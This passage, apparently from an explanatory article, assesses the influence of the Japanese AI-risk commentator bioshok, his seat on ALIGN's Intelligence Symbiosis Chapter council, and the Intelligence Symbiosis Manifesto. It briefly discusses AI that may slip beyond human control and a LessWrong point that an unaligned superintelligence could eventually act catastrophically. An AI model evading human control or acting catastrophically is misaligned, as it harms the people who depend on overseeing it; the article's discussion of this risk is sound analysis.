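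The clearest sign of recognition is bioshok's seat on a council. AI Alignment Network's *Intelligence Symbiosis Chapter* (2026), the website of the chapter that ALIGN launched on 1 January 2026, lists a chairperson and 13 councillors. Most are listed with a university, a company or a research field, such as legal philosophy, robotics or computational neuroscience. bioshok's entry mentions only sharing information about AI risk on X. Evidently, some people who work on AI in Japan know the posts and think they qualify bioshok to sit with academics.

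The council's activities are less clear. The launch announcement left the chapter's mission to be set out later, and the site's news items up to March 2026 cover the launch, a new logo and a relaunch of the site. The chapter wants to organise research and other activities on "intelligence symbiosis", and invites people who work on machine ethics or AI "immune systems" to collaborate.

The idea comes from Yamakawa's *The Intelligence Symbiosis Manifesto* (June 2025), which starts from the worry that people may not be able to control AI as it becomes more general and autonomous. Relying on control alone would then be dangerous, so people should also build good relations with the most advanced AIs and encourage them to develop ethical principles that respect the well-being of humans and other intelligences. The announcement presents this as a Japanese alternative to the Western focus on guardrails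 and alignment, and draws on a tradition of welcoming robots as companions.

One LessWrong reader objected that equal coexistence with a superintelligence would require solving the alignment or control problem, since otherwise the AI would eventually do something catastrophic. Another replied that the manifesto implies *more* work on alignment, and that coexistence wouldn't have to be equal and might still help if an AI turned out to be partly aligned. The point about equality fits badly with the announcement, which calls for "equal coexistence with AI", although the sentence that people sign doesn't mention equality. The first reader's objection is hard to answer, because an AI that reliably protects human well-being is already aligned in the sense that matters most.

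bioshok's own opinion of all this is unknown. The pseudonym isn't among the nine early signatories, but people could sign later, and anonymously. Someone could also join the council because the subject is important, or to argue for more work on control, without believing everything in the manifesto.

None of this shows that bioshok has changed anyone's mind or any policy. Good evidence would include a researcher crediting the 2024 guide with bringing them into the field, or a government document citing it, but neither has been found. Japan's new AI safety organisations date from the same year as the guide, but this is weak evidence of its influence because the country's policy debate began much earlier.
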